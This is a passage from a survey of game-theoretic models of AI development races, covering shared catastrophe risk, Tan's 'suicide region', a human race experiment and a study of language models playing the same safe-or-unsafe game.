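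These models replace the rising hazard with a constant monthly chance of finishing, as in a patent race, and a single random draw at the finish that determines whether catastrophe occurs. The firms get no warning that the finish is near, so they never reach a point at which they would stop.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. His players each choose how loosely to restrict their technology. The loosest one determines the danger, and a catastrophe follows if it passes an unknown threshold. Looser restrictions also improve a player's chance of winning a prize P, where losing the contest is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs 1. When N players are level, the temptation to go slightly further is proportional to

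P·(N − 1) / (N·(N + P))

If P is below 1, this expression is highest with two players, and each additional player makes the race less reckless. With a prize of 0.1, it falls from 0.024 with two players to 0.016 with five. With a prize of 10, it rises from 0.42 to 0.53 over the same range. Added players dilute everyone's prize but not the loss from a catastrophe, so a large group of players with little to win becomes careful. In the score contest, developers lose only their profits in a catastrophe, which corresponds to an infinitely large P. The expression is then 1 − 1/N, and every added rival makes the race more reckless. Whether mergers would help in these models therefore depends on how much worse a catastrophe is for a developer than losing the race.

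### When danger drops out of the decision

The hazard-rate results conflict most sharply with those of Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models deployment and was first posted in December 2025. In the hazard-rate baseline, a higher hazard can only bring the stopping ceiling forward. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

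Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability q, and if it isn't, both players lose D. Assuming the winner takes everything, their payoffs are

deploying first = q·V − (1 − q)·D − I

following = −(1 − q)·D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/q, however large D is. But deployment by itself has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − q)·D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". The table uses q = 0.8 and I = 1.

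| Loss to each player, D | Value at which players deploy | Value at which deploying first breaks even | Value at which the pair breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

The range grows because the break-even value rises while the players still deploy at the same value. Greater danger therefore makes the same deployments worse but doesn't cause new ones.

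That changes if each player thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a player puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 75. With D = 10, it would deploy once its AGI was worth 0.625, instead of 1.25. With D = 20, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing, to keep its rival from deploying first. The developers who worry most about catastrophe can therefore be the quickest to deploy, provided they also distrust their rivals' precautions.

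All of this depends on what happens if a player waits. With V = 3 and D = 10, deploying first is worth −0.6, waiting while the rival deploys is worth −2, and both players get 0 if neither deploys. A player should therefore go first if it expects its rival to deploy, and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. This gives two equilibria, and comparing only the leader with the follower misses the one in which both hold back. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that his game starts with the race already under way, so the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of some races, but it is an assumption about the rival and doesn't follow from the catastrophe being shared.

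The hazard-rate game produces the same result if the rival behaves the same way. In the earlier example with a constant hazard, if the rival never stops, racing is better than stopping whatever the hazard rate, because stopping gives up profit without reducing the danger. In the baseline game, a developer that stops at the ceiling knows its rival will follow, so stopping ends the danger and a higher hazard makes stopping more attractive. Polborn's model also suggests that the effect of higher risk depends on whether a player's own choice changes the danger. Catastrophe is a single draw there too, but a riskier technology can still restrain the players, because a player that goes further than the rest adds danger that would not otherwise exist.

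So the results differ according to whether a model assumes that holding back reduces the danger, not whether the danger comes all at once. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game is an intermediate case. A leader may slow down even if its rival always races, because the world is safer until the rival catches up. Tan allows for something similar when reliable monitoring shows that the rival can't deploy for a long time. The leader can then ignore the rival for a while and work on safety.

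Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead. With q = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 10, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the value of a safe AGI would raise the deployment threshold to 6.25, the level at which the pair breaks even. A penalty of 20, twice D, charged only to the deployer of an unsafe system would have the same effect. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral for twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so prize-sharing looks more practical for the worst risks.

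### A race played by people and language models

These models assume that players choose by calculation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people choose in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

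The player in front won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner, or each tied player, then risked losing all earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. They found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high in the regression's reference case if the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but that effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

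People's apparent indifference to the maximum risk is weaker evidence than it looks, because players can gain by taking a little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and has an expected payoff of about 99, after allowing for a 10 percent risk of losing everything.

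The game also differs from a race with a shared catastrophe because the loser is completely protected. At the 90 percent maximum, a player whose opponent always chooses Unsafe would expect only 6.8 from also choosing Unsafe for nine rounds. By choosing Safe once, the player would lose the race but keep 16.6. In Tan's model, falling behind offers no protection. The experiment therefore shows something about how people react to rivals, but it doesn't test whether a shared danger restrains them.

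In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and GPT-5-nano differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. A clustering method found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Small changes to the prompt also affected GPT-5-nano's choices. When the prompt didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading, in races with three to five players. When the prompt described an executive with a high appetite for risk,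 it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading.

A language model may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence of how companies or governments would behave, though they may become more relevant if AI agents start making such choices for developers.

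### Choosing between a single draw and a hazard rate

Modelling catastrophe as a single random draw at the finish suits a danger that comes from one identifiable act. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The years of work before the test carried none of this risk, and the test settled the question. Polborn uses this case to motivate his model. A hazard rate that rose throughout the project would misrepresent the danger.

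AI fits these models less well, because OpenAI's models have already caused harm before release and no single launch ends the race. If each new release carries a separate small chance of catastrophe, the repeated risk can be expressed as a hazard rate. A 1 percent chance per release, with a release every three months, gives −ln(0.99)/3, or about 0.34 percent a month. This is step hazard, because releasing twice as often doubles the monthly rate but doesn't change the total risk from a fixed number of releases.

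A hazard can also rise so steeply near the end that it resembles a single draw at the finish, as in Gan's scenario. But with a steep hazard, developers could still stop in the last months if they saw the danger rising. If they couldn't see it, or couldn't agree to stop in time, a single draw may be the better approximation.

Whichever form a modeller chooses, it helps to state a developer's chance of catastrophe if it holds back and its rival doesn't. If that chance is the same as when both go ahead, greater danger won't restrain a developer that expects its rival to continue, but if it is lower, danger can lead a developer to hold back even if its rival continues. Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens fit the second case. Each can have its own leak, as a Soviet biological weapons laboratory did at Sverdlovsk, so a laboratory that stops removes its share of the hazard whatever the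 others do.
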